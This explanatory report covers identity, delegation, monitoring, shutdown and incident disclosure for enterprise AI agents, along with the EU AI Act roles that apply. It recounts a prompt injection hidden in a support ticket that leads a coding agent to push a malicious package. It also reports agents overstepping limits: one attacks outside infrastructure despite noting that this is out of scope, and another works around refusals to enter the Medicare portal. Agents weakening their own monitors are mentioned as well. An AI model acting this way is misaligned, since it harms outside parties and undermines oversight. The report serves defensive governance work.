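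| Its own identity | Whatever the company granted it, here the accounts of every office it serves | The agent, but not who asked | The identity team, without affecting other programs |
| Its own identity, on her behalf | The Leeds accounts, if the database checks both sets of rights | The agent and the accountant | The identity team, which can disable the agent or only its right to act for her |

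The last arrangement is best for an agent that answers employees' questions. It doesn't work for an agent that compiles a report every night, because no user is present. That agent needs its own identity, with rights only to the data in the report.

The first arrangement is the easiest to set up. NIST warned against it in August in *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), the first of a series of posts on agent identity. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* explains that NIST worries that nobody can establish afterwards who carried out an action, which matters a great deal for a bank transfer or a disclosure of medical data. NIST also warns about agents that run on an employee's computer with all of that employee's rights, because the company can't track them in a central register. NIST doesn't expect companies to give up local agents, so it suggests confining them to strict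 sandboxes.

### What companies do now

Many companies use several of these arrangements at once. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports on a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. When an agent acts, 52% of organisations identify it by a workload identity, which belongs to an application or other software. Another 43% use a shared service account, 36% give the agent a dedicated identity and 31% let it use a human's. Respondents could choose several answers, and 12% weren't sure.

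The survey had no separate question about agents that present their own identity when acting for a user. The closest figure is the 23% of organisations that usually base an agent's access on the permissions of the person making the request, but this would include organisations whose agents log in as that person.

Baron also asked whom organisations hold responsible when an agent does something unintended:

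| Held responsible | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Security or IT team | 28% |
| Development or engineering team | 25% |
| Business or product owner | 18% |
| Not sure | 15% |
| Several teams together | 9% |
| The user who started the agent | 6% |

Almost a third of organisations let agents use a human's identity, but only 6% hold the user responsible. In many of these organisations, the log must therefore list the agent's actions under a user whom the organisation doesn't blame. It is probably fairer not to blame an accountant, for example, for a query she never saw, but the log then doesn't help to find the responsible team.

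In the survey, 32% of respondents said they could very clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. The survey's summary overstates the result by describing the other 68% as organisations that "cannot clearly distinguish" them. In another question, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to whoever or whatever started it. Respondents seem too confident about access. While 57% were moderately or very confident that their agents had suitable access, 74% agreed that agents often get more than they need, so at least three in ten seem to believe both. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

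1Password's later survey found even less agreement about who is accountable. Help Net Security reports that 65% of respondents thought their company holds the wrong person accountable, and 5% said the agent itself was accountable. On average, agents accessed about twice as much data as anyone had approved.

Companies that have had AI breaches often lack adequate access controls. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) covers 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach of some kind. More than 20% reported a breach aimed at AI models or applications, up from 13% a year earlier (IBM, 2025). Of the companies with an AI-related incident, 92% had inadequate access controls for their AI systems (Joos, 2026), down from 97% in 2025.

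These percentages don't prove that missing controls caused the breaches, because many companies without a breach may lack the same controls. They also cover AI systems in general, including chatbots that can't take any action. But agents depend on connections to other software, and Joos adds that in about one in five affected companies the attackers got in through such a connection: a compromised programming interface, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service.

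### The intersection of two sets of rights

An agent with its own identity can easily become a "confused deputy" that uses its rights on behalf of people who lack them. For example, a company might let its budget agent read all the accounts and the payroll because the agent serves every office and the finance director. If an accountant asks the agent what her manager earns, the database checks only the agent's rights and returns the salary.

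The remedy is to allow only what both the agent and the user may do, which is the intersection of their rights:

*permitted access = agent's rights ∩ user's rights*

| Data | Agent may read it | Accountant may read it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds accounts | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| York accounts | Yes | No | Refused |
| Payroll | Yes | No | Refused |
| The accountant's email | No | Yes | Refused |

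In the payroll row, the accountant can't use the agent's rights. In the email row, the agent can't use all of the accountant's rights, so an instruction planted in an invoice can't make it search her mailbox. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends checking both sets of rights before any data moves. It says four critical vulnerabilities with this pattern, with severity scores of 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, affected Anthropic, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce in 2025.

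The rule gives less protection when the user has wide rights. The finance director may read everything the agent may read, so a planted instruction could reach all of it. In the ticket case, the developer was allowed to push code, so the rule would have blocked the push only if the company had withheld that right from the agent. The company therefore has to keep the agent's own rights narrow as well.

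Some useful tasks also need data that the user isn't allowed to see. The accountant might want to compare her office's travel costs with the company average, which depends on York's accounts. The company could build a tool that reads all the accounts but returns only the average. This is safer than giving the agent or the accountant access to York's records, though with only two offices she could work out York's figure from the average.

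A check at the database also can't control what happens to data the agent already has. If the agent read the payroll on the finance director's behalf yesterday and kept notes, it may repeat them to the accountant today without querying the database again. If she asks her question in a group chat, everyone in the group sees the answer, including people who aren't allowed to read the Leeds accounts. The harness would have to keep each user's notes separate and check the permissions of everyone who will receive the answer.

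### How delegation works

Most online services handle delegation with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. The program gets an access token, a piece of data that the service accepts as proof of permission. A simplified token for the budget agent might look like this:

```
{
  "subject":  "leeds-accountant",
  "actor":    "budget-agent",
  "audience": "finance-database",
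  "scope":    "accounts.read",
  "expires":  "14:30"
}
```

The subject is the user whose rights apply, and the actor is the agent that uses them. The audience is the one service that should accept the token. The scope lists what the agent may do on that service, and the token expires at 14:30.

The accountant's first login doesn't produce this token. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* describes how Entra, Microsoft's identity service, handles the process:

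1. The accountant signs in to the agent's application. Entra issues a token with her as the subject and the application as the audience.
2. She asks her question, and the model requests a database query.
3. The application can't send its token to the database, because the token has the wrong audience. It presents the token to Entra and asks for one that the database will accept.
4. Entra checks the company's access policies again and issues the second token.
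5. The database checks that token and returns the accounts.

Steps 3 and 4 are called token exchange. Without the limit on audience, every service would accept the same token, and a malicious tool server could use the one it received to log in to the database as the accountant. According to Microsoft, the exchange can take place in the agent's application, in other software the company has written, on the AI platform or in the MCP server. Whoever runs that component handles the accountant's tokens and has to protect them.

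Scopes are often too broad to express what the user wants. For example, "accounts.read" doesn't limit the agent to Leeds or to June, so the database still has to look up the accountant's own rights. According to @IT, NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that could let the agent request only the Leeds accounts for June. The services on both sides have to support it.

A short expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. NIST also mentions DPoP, which makes a token useless without a secret key that the agent holds. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* combines both ideas in credentials that are created for a single task and expire when it ends. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines for protecting tokens from misuse.

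Few companies seem to work this way yet. In Baron's survey, only 20% of organisations replaced agents' credentials continuously or after each use, 9% rarely or never did, and 33% didn't know. In the 1Password survey, 40% of developers gave agents access that outlasted the task. Expiry can also cause problems. A network administrator told 1Password that an agent using an expired credential had caused a major outage, and that finding the cause took a long time because the company kept almost no records of such accounts.

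When an agent works for hours, its access token expires before it finishes. The usual solution is to give the application a second, longer-lasting token that it can use to request new access tokens. A company that wants short-lived access has to limit this second token as well, because anyone who steals it can keep requesting new access tokens.

### Agent identities in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft's commercial product Entra supports three of the possibilities. An agent can act on behalf of a signed-in user, which Microsoft calls the most common pattern, or use its own agent identity. It can also have a user account with its own mailbox and calendar, like an employee. Administrators control access with Conditional Access policies, such as one that blocks every agent the finance department hasn't approved.

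TecnoAndroid reports a gap in this system when an agent acts on a user's behalf. Entra attributes risky activity to the user, and a policy aimed at the agent doesn't cover its requests. Microsoft's documentation confirms that administrators have to assign the policy to users or groups, because Entra issues the token to the user. Even a rule about network locations depends on where the user signs in, not where the agent runs.

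It is harder to confirm that Entra attributes an agent's risk to the user. That would make sense, since the user is the token's subject, but Microsoft doesn't mention it in its list of risk detections for agents. One detection on the list does the reverse and flags an agent that signs in for a user who is already under suspicion. All the detections for agents are "offline", so Entra makes them after the sign-in, when the agent may already have read the data.

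The gap in policies matters when a user is allowed to do something that the agent shouldn't do. Suppose a payroll clerk uses the budget agent, and the company never wants the agent to read the payroll. A policy that blocks the agent's identity wouldn't apply when the agent acts for the clerk, and a policy that blocks the clerk would stop her from doing her job. The company could instead apply the intersection rule and refuse the agent permission to read the payroll on anyone's behalf. This seems the better solution, but administrators who rely on the agent policy may not realise that they need it.

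If a company has no policy for agents, Entra allows all agents' token requests, according to Microsoft. Entra also treats an agent's identity and its user account as separate, so a policy for one doesn't cover the other. An agent that uses an API key, a fixed password for software, bypasses Entra's policies. When an agent acts as itself, the only available response is to block it, because a program can't confirm a login on a phone as an employee can.

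An administrator who knows where to look can tell agents from people in Entra's logs. An agent's sign-in appears in the log for software when it uses its own identity, and among those of users when it uses its own user account. Changes to agents' identities are harder to follow. In the preview version, Microsoft listed as a known issue that its audit logs didn't distinguish agent identities from other kinds.

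### Guidance from Anthropic and NIST

Zero trust is the principle that a system should check every request, even one from inside the company's network. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* applies this principle to agents in three tiers, called Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. It recommends permissions for each task and identities based on cryptographic keys, which are much harder to fake than a name in a log. Even at the Foundation tier, companies should replace fixed credentials with short-lived ones, according to the Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework*.

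According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, each *instance* of an agent should have its own identifier, which it keeps for as long as it exists and which appears in its logs and access requests. If 40 accountants each run a copy of the budget agent and an attacker takes over one, the company can shut off that copy without stopping the other 39. This is good advice, and it requires much more than the coding agent in the ticket case had. But Anthropic addresses it to the companies that deploy agents, so the customer has to issue and withdraw all these identities.

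NIST's plans are similar but less complete. In February 2026 it published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents, which drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed it with ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the main ideas:

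- Every agent has an identity separate from the people it works for, and the company can trace it to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and people become involved when the stakes are high.
- What the agent is permitted to do doesn't depend on what it decides to try.
- The agent can't alter the record of its actions.

NIST considers several of these necessary to stop a confused deputy. The intersection rule, for example, fails if the database relies on the agent to report truthfully whom it is working for. NIST also says "guardrails alone are insufficient", which agrees with AWS's argument for putting limits outside the agent.

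The principles aren't binding, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet meet all of them. NIST plans to demonstrate working systems and then publish a practice guide. Until then, a company can use the principles to decide what to ask vendors.

### Who owns the identity

Someone has to issue an agent's identity, decide what the agent may do and withdraw the identity when the work ends. TecnoAndroid found that only two of the five schemes it compared assign ownership of the identity, and that those two divide it differently. It doesn't name them, but Microsoft's and the Cloud Security Alliance's fit best, since AWS, Anthropic and CoSAI don't say who owns the identity.

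Microsoft makes the customer responsible for identity and access in its general matrix. In Entra, it divides the work between two people at the customer. The *sponsor* decides whether the company still needs the agent, approves extensions of its access and authorises its suspension. The *owner* handles technical operations and incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance also uses the term "owner", but usually means the company itself. That owner is accountable for everything the agent does, which would include how the agent uses its credentials. A company that follows both schemes should write down which kind of owner it means.

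Microsoft's division is the most practical, because the person who knows whether the budget agent is still useful is rarely the one who can repair its access. It also gives the company someone to ask about old agents. A disabled agent can't get new tokens, but its permissions stay in the directory. Microsoft warns that turning the agent back on restores them all without a new approval. The sponsor should decide when to retire the agent, and the owner should then delete its permissions. In Baron's survey, specialist identity teams had the main say over agents' access at only 9% of organisations, and another 9% had no clear owner for it.

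### Across company boundaries

All of this works best inside one company. Suppose the Leeds office went over budget because a cleaning firm charged it twice. The budget agent now has to check the firm's billing website and ask the firm's agent for a refund.

The cleaning firm doesn't use the buyer's directory, so it can't recognize an Entra identity unless the two companies have agreed to trust each other's tokens. Many buyers would instead give the agent an API key for the website. The firm's log would then show only the customer's name, not the agent's or the accountant's. The website also couldn't apply the intersection rule, because it has no record of which invoices the accountant may see at her own company.

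The problem grows if the cleaning firm's agent passes the refund to a payment company's agent. The accountant authorised a refund for one invoice, and that limit should still apply after both handovers. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, which carry the details of the original permission through a chain of calls. But each company must still trust the one before it and enforce a limit that somebody else set. TecnoAndroid reports that Anthropic also regards authentication and permissions between agents as an open problem.

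The Cipher Brief article argues for a neutral, open system for establishing which organisation stands behind an agent, similar to the one that translates internet names into addresses. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system, designed by China, that links each agent to a verified person or company but hides the name from the businesses the agent deals with. One government agency knows the identity, and another knows which agent belongs to that identity. An investigator with legal authority has to get both pieces of information to find out who is behind an agent.

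This could help an outsider whose website an agent has damaged, because it would make the agent traceable to a legal person. But the privacy depends on trusting the state, since He and colleagues admit that a government able to compel both agencies can identify anyone. They wrote before the launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 and give no results from use. Some of them work for organisations that run the system. The system also wouldn't establish whether the accountant had authorised the refund, because someone can know who is behind an agent without knowing what that person allowed it to do.

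According to TecnoAndroid, identity is the only thing that connects all the steps of the ticket case, and the only place where one party can control the scope, expiry and revocation of the agent's access. That is true only if every service recognises the same identity, but an agent usually holds a separate token or key for each vendor, and each vendor decides how long its credential lasts. If the buyer disables the budget agent in Entra, the API key for the cleaning firm's website still works. TecnoAndroid's advice to list every agent's credentials at every vendor is therefore useful, because the company needs to know which keys to cancel.

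## Who watches the agent, who can stop it and who must report

A company that has listed an agent's keys must also notice when to cancel them, but many companies see less of what their agents do than they think. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. 84% claimed they could see how AI systems access their data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

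### One attack in three logs

TecnoAndroid points out that no supplier saw everything the agent did in the support-ticket incident. The invented entries below show what an investigator might find a week later, after someone discovers the malicious package.

| Log | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 14:02:14 | Session 7f3 requests ticket 5521 |
| Ticket server | 14:05:14 | Developer's token reads ticket 5521 |
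| Harness | 14:04:40 | Session 7f3 runs a command to push a change |
| GitHub | 14:04:41 | Developer's account pushes a change |

The investigator starts from GitHub's entry, which contains the developer's name but no session number. If the developer had four sessions open that afternoon, only the time connects the push to session 7f3. The ticket server's clock is also three minutes fast, so its log shows the ticket being read half a minute after the push. Anyone who trusted that log would conclude the ticket couldn't have caused the change.

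To join the logs, the company needs synchronised clocks, a right of access to any logs that other companies hold, and a shared identifier, such as the session number, that every system records. The identifier is probably the hardest to get, because the ticket server and GitHub would both have to store it. A harness could instead write the session number into the description of every change it pushes. The harness would have to add the number itself, because planted text could make the model leave it out.

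The model provider may not be able to fill the gap. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to connect separate API requests into sessions of agent activity. Some of the records may also belong to parties that the company using the agent has never heard of. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* found that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appear to call a second AI service to fulfil a request. The company's logs would normally include the call to the connector, but not what the connector then sent to the second service.

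Hu and colleagues argue that existing records suit failures of single components and are too coarse to trace responsibility across several parties. They also object that investigators use these records only after harm has occurred. They want systems to estimate each party's contribution while the agent is still running, so that someone can intervene. Their preliminary experiments suggest that the early steps of a run contain enough information to do this. In the ticket case, the companies would have to share records within seconds, but they may not share them even after a week.

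### What CoSAI wants on record

CoSAI lists what an agent's telemetry, the stream of records about its work, has to include:

- the agent's identity and the context of the session
- calls to tools and programming interfaces, with their parameters
- the model's chain of reasoning, if available
- communications between agents
- cases where a human overrode the agent
- attempts to cross a boundary

The first two items would connect the developer's request to the push. But the list omits tool results, and the planted text arrived in one. A harness could record that the agent read ticket 5521 without keeping the ticket's text. The investigator could get the text from the ticket system, unless somebody had edited or deleted it by then. The last item wouldn't help either, because the agent had permission to push code and didn't cross a boundary.

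CoSAI doesn't oblige anyone to supply everything the investigator needs. It counts agent telemetry as evidence for the application layer, for which it holds the developer and the harness maker accountable. But its minimum evidence from a harness maker includes only documents about the agent's behaviour and override mechanism and an auditor's report, not logs. CoSAI also doesn't require GitHub or the operator of the ticket server to record a session number or open their logs to the company. AWS asks for logs too but, as with its other controls, doesn't say who should keep them. A company that wants access to its suppliers' logs therefore has to write that access into its contracts.

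The evidence that CoSAI requires grows with the agent's autonomy:

| Level | Records | Proof that controls work |
|---|---|---|
| L0 and L1 | The tools the agent may use, and standard application logs | No override tests, since a person starts every action |
| L2 and L3 | Also the agent's reasoning and its attempts to cross boundaries | Evidence that approvals or guardrails work, and quarterly override tests |
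| L4 and L5 | Also all actions and messages between agents, with continuous telemetry at L5 | Regular access reviews, kill-switch tests, and tests of escalation through all the intervention tiers |

### How much an agent does before someone stops it

CoSAI says a human must be able to intervene immediately in any autonomous agent. The application developer builds the override mechanism, and the organisation is accountable for the policies and training that go with it. The table below shows CoSAI's example of five tiers of intervention. The last column, added here, shows how many calls an agent making one call a second could complete within the response time.

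| Tier | Trigger | Response time | Authority | Calls completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, soft guidance | Minor threshold breach | No fixed time | Automated | No limit |
| T2, active redirect | Agent approaches a boundary | 5 minutes | AI operations | 300 |
| T3, pause and review | Policy breach | 1 minute | Senior AI operations | 60 |
| T4, immediate halt | Safety violation | 10 seconds | Incident commander | 10 |
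| T5, emergency shutdown | Existential risk | Immediate | Security chief or executive | 0, in theory |

These numbers assume that the company notices the trigger at once. CoSAI doesn't specify when the clock starts, so a fuller calculation would be:

*calls completed = calls per second × (seconds to detect + seconds to respond)*

If the alert takes ten minutes to reach someone, an agent in T3 completes 660 calls instead of 60. Five sub-agents working at the same speed would complete 3,300.

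One call a second is fast for an agent that must query its model between steps. But the number of calls doesn't measure the damage, since one command can delete 40,000 records. Many agents also finish quickly. Claude Code's median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so more than half of its turns would end before the one-minute limit in T3.

The ticket attack needed only one push. If the company had a policy against unapproved packages, that push would breach it, and a senior member of the operations team would have a minute to pause the agent. The damage would already be done, but pausing the agent could still prevent a second push, and the team might remove the package before it reached customers.

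Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports that independent researchers scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents and found that 38% complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly react. Another 37% have good logging but poor defences, so their logs would mainly help after an incident.

The two highest tiers also depend on people who are unlikely to respond that fast. An incident commander can hardly read an alert, understand it and decide within ten seconds, especially at night. The tiers make more sense if the incident commander and the security chief decide in advance which events should stop an agent automatically. T2 and T3 are better suited to harm that accumulates. If an agent sends out one customer record per second, stopping it after a minute would limit the leak to about 60 records, compared with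 3,600 after an hour. For a single irreversible action, the company needs an approval or a delay before it takes effect.

### What monitoring misses

A model's reasoning can reveal problems that a list of its actions doesn't. During the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents noted that attacking external infrastructure was outside the intended scope, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it", according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026). A monitor that scanned the agent's reasoning for such remarks could have raised an alarm.

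The customer may not receive this text, however, because the model provider decides how much of the reasoning to release. CoSAI allows for this with the words "if available" in its telemetry list, but under its evidence rules, telemetry at L2 and L3 should capture reasoning chains, which a company can't do if its provider withholds them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, also advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim rather than evidence. Because agents have weakened their own monitors, the article recommends relying on logs that the receiving system creates and the agent can't reach.

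Full logs create a second problem, because they contain copies of whatever the agent read. If an agent works with personnel files, its log may contain salaries and medical notes. CoSAI warns that an agent's reasoning steps and tool calls may count as records under data regulations. It leaves each organisation's governance staff to decide whether retention schedules apply. It also requires platform providers to offer settings for how long logs are kept, but doesn't suggest a period.

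Keeping logs only briefly protects privacy but can destroy evidence. TechRadar reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would by then have had no record of the session in them. A sensible compromise would be to keep the contents of each session briefly and basic facts, such as the session number, time, tool and account, for a year or more. In the ticket case, those facts would lead the investigator to the right ticket, whose text might still be in the ticket system.

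Some activity never reaches the company's monitoring. Help Net Security explains that when an employee connects an AI tool to email or files by clicking "allow", the data moves directly between cloud services and bypasses the company's network, where data loss prevention tools could inspect it. Software that monitors employees' computers also misses agents that run inside another vendor's platform.

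Harmful actions that look normal are the hardest to catch. TechRadar recommends recording how each agent usually behaves in the systems it uses and raising an alert when that behavior changes. This could catch an invoice agent that suddenly reads personnel files. It would be less useful in the ticket case, because coding agents push changes every day and the agent uses the developer's token, which makes their activity hard to tell apart. An agent with its own identity would be easier to monitor, but a single malicious package might still not look unusual enough to trigger an alert.

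### Cutting off access everywhere

Once the company has detected the attack, it has to stop the agent in several places. Each step below leaves something running.

| Step | Who can usually take it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| End the session | Developer or harness administrator | Scheduled runs and other sessions |
| Disable the agent's account | The company's identity team | Keys and tokens from other vendors |
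| Revoke the GitHub token | Developer or whoever manages the GitHub account | The malicious change, if nobody removes it |
| Revoke access to the ticket server | The server's administrator | Notes and copies the agent has already made |
| Cancel work passed to another agent | That agent's operator | Anything the second agent has already done |

Disabling an account doesn't always cancel its existing access tokens. Some services accept a token until it expires, without checking whether the account is still active. At one call a second, an agent whose token has 30 minutes left could make another 1,800 calls to such a service, even if disabling its account took only ten seconds.

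Old agents make this harder. Arrakis Security examined thousands of its customers' agents over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents hadn't run in 60 days, and 44% hadn't run in 180 days, Help Net Security reports. Some of these may still be needed, but only every three months. However, someone outside the company could trigger about a quarter of the dormant agents, and 19% of all the agents had keys and tokens in their settings that never expired. Arrakis's chief executive blames the fact that in most companies nobody is responsible for removing agents that people have stopped using.

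An agent's forgotten connection to another system can be dangerous even if the agent never runs again. In the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach, attackers stole the access tokens that an AI chat tool held for its customers' Salesforce systems and used them to copy data from hundreds of companies. Stopping the chat tool wouldn't have invalidated the stolen tokens. Each customer needed to know that the tool had access and who could revoke it.

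TecnoAndroid advises companies to prepare a way to revoke an agent's access at every provider and to test it beforehand. A company could do this by revoking all of one agent's access and then trying its old credentials at each provider. Every attempt should fail, and the company should record how long the revocation took. CoSAI's kill-switch tests don't explicitly cover other providers, so a company could pass them while the agent's keys still worked at another provider.

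Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout told Observer that large companies have agents on many clouds and applications and need to govern them together. She doesn't think the industry has fully solved this. Raghu Nandakumara of the security vendor Illumio would make the security chief responsible for how quickly the company can stop an agent, and the business leader who approved the agent responsible for the outcome. This division is reasonable if the security chief has authority over every connected system, including those that a sales or finance department bought on its own.

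### The Medicare portal

Suppliers must also tell each other, and anyone their agents have harmed, when something goes wrong. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was researching public spending on medicine and found a way around blocks on some of the portal's information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026).

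OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records. A later government review also found that the agent hadn't accessed sensitive personal data, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports. The damage was small, but the notification was slow:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
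|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| August | OpenAI discovers the access | 44 to 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a general government mailbox | 84 |
| 15 September | OpenAI reports it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 89 |
| 24 September | The government makes it public | 98 |

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) gives the August and September dates for OpenAI. More than half of the 84 days had passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. It found out only because the July attack on Hugging Face had led it to review its models' activity. It then took another 10 to 40 days to notify the government. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay but also said the investigation would examine why the government's own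 systems hadn't detected the breach.

The evidence was split between OpenAI, which ran the agent and could later find the activity in its own records, and the government, which ran the portal. The delay could have been much shorter if either had noticed the agent working around the refusals. OpenAI was better placed to notice because it could have monitored how its agent responded when a website refused a request, whereas a portal on an old government system receives many failed requests, most of them harmless.

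CoSAI wouldn't have settled who had to notify the Australian government. It makes platform providers responsible for giving notice of incidents on their platforms, but gives no role an explicit duty to notify an outsider. Its sample question about incident response covers detection, containment, removal of the threat and lessons learned, but not notification.

In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate very capable agents. TechRadar criticises the practices for mainly addressing the organisations that run the agents, although about half of the incidents the laboratories had disclosed reached an outside party. The practices cover monitoring the model, harness, host and network, but not the identities and tokens that agents use. They also treat an action caused by prompt injection as one the agent was instructed to take,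 so the ticket attack wouldn't count as a loss of control, even though nobody at the company had asked for the change.

Companies often disclose agent incidents late. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold Security collected 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 and found a median of 70 days between the first harmful action and disclosure. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. The true delays may be longer, because the collection leaves out undisclosed incidents.

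A supplier that detects a problem with an agent should notify the organisation that deployed it, which should then notify the people affected. In the ticket case, the harness maker might discover the attack, but only the company knows which customers installed its software. Suppliers should give a first warning when they have good reason to suspect harm, even if they don't yet know the cause, because their customers can revoke a token without a full explanation. Any legal deadlines apply separately, and the company shouldn't have to wait for its supplier's investigation to meet them.

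### Checking that the controls work

A supplier can promise good logs and quick notification that it can't deliver, so CoSAI accepts several kinds of evidence, including policies, technical documents, logs, test results and statements from outside auditors. It requires harness makers and platform providers to supply a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. The report helps check access to servers, but it may reveal little about how an agent reacts to a planted instruction. Help Net Security reports that in the assessment of 100 agents, 83% of the defences that suppliers claimed had no independent verification. Isolation of running agents, which does a lot to limit damage, was among the hardest to verify.

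AIUC-1, a newer standard for the security of AI agents, puts more emphasis on technical controls than general frameworks such as NIST's and ISO 42001. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* covers a briefing by the consortium behind AIUC-1, which worked with a Stanford research lab and more than 40 security executives. The general frameworks call for risk committees and documentation, but don't specify how to validate the values in a tool call, log prompt injections or test whether a failure can spread between agents. Validation could stop a $4,800 refund, and a log of prompt injections would have helped the investigator in the ticket case.

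Nancy Wang of 1Password, quoted in the same article, recommends running a set of attacks automatically whenever the model, instructions or settings change. Human experts would investigate only the differences in the results. These automated tests are a good addition to CoSAI's quarterly tests, since an update the day after a quarterly test can make its results obsolete.

No one yet knows whether any of this reduces incidents. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads the Stanford lab, says no large long-term studies compare incident rates between organisations with technically specific frameworks and those with broader governance. He considers AIUC-1 too new and the field too young for a controlled comparison. He expects specific controls to work better and compares them to multi-factor authentication, which reduced breaches in a way that general policies couldn't. He also says early adopters report faster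 purchasing and easier audits, but these don't measure security, and he co-founded Virtue AI, which published a case study on such controls.

The analogy with multi-factor authentication is plausible, but securing an agent that can choose among dozens of tools is a broader problem. A study would also have to account for two biases. Careful companies are more likely to adopt a demanding standard, so they might have fewer incidents even without it. Companies with better logs also discover more incidents, which could make a good standard look harmful. Researchers could reduce the second bias by running the same test attacks at every company and counting how many succeed, instead of relying on the incidents each company notices.

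## What law and contracts add

None of the responsibility schemes sets a penalty for a supplier that withholds its logs or ships a broken control. CoSAI leaves the consequences of a failure to regulation, contracts and company policy, and advises companies to specify them in their contracts with each supplier. Under its implementation plan, companies review those contracts in the second week and later add the responsibility tables to them.

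### Which texts bind

| Text | Force | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Fines, or an order to withdraw a system from the market |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary, but following it creates a presumption that the provider complies with the Act | Having to prove compliance another way |
| CoSAI's framework | Advice | Nothing, unless a contract includes it |
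| Singapore's framework for agents | Advice | Nothing directly |
| NIST's control overlays | Advice | Nothing, unless a contract or another rule requires them |
| A contract with a supplier | Binds only the parties to it | Damages, or whatever remedy the contract sets |

Under Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026), organisations that deploy agents should remain accountable for what the agents do. This approach is closer to the Cloud Security Alliance's concept of an agent owner than to CoSAI's shifting accountability. NIST's overlays adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. Its August 2025 plan included one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. The overlays can help a security team choose controls, but they don't specify which supplier pays if a control is missing.

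### Roles under the EU AI Act

The AI Act does impose duties on suppliers. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, examine how it applies to agents. They distinguish three roles:

| Role | Main duties on security and oversight |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Give companies that build on the model a good understanding of what it can and can't do. For the most advanced models, also test them against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
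| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks throughout the system's life, make it accurate and resistant to manipulation, and design it so that people can oversee and stop it |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs and suspend it if serious risks appear |

A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education. A coding agent that fixes bugs would normally fall outside both groups. In the support-ticket case, the model provider would have duties under the Act, but nobody would have the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

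### A hiring agent on a bought model

Employment is one of the listed areas. Suppose a delivery company rents a model and builds an agent that reads applications, ranks the candidates and emails those it rejects. The Act's text, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The company is therefore the system's provider, even if it never sells the agent. It is also the deployer because it uses the agent.

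As the provider, the company has to find out whether, for example, hidden text in a CV can move a candidate to the top of the list. It also has to build a way for a recruiter to override the ranking. As the deployer, it has to assign a recruiter with enough training and authority to use that override. The model provider owes the company information about the model, but the company can't pass its own duties back.

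A company that buys more of the agent may still become its provider:

| What the company does | Its role |
|---|---|
| Buys a finished hiring agent and uses it as instructed | Deployer |
| Puts its own name on a bought hiring agent | Provider |
| Changes a bought hiring agent substantially, in a way the original compliance assessment didn't foresee | Provider |
| Uses a general office agent to rank applicants, although its vendor intended it for other work | Provider |

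The last case could easily happen by accident, since someone in the personnel department may only have to write a new instruction. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, changed what the original vendor must then do for the company. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the vendor must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the company targeted access for testing. But the vendor has none of these duties if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses. Many vendors will probably specify this, leaving the company with a provider's duties and no help from the vendor.

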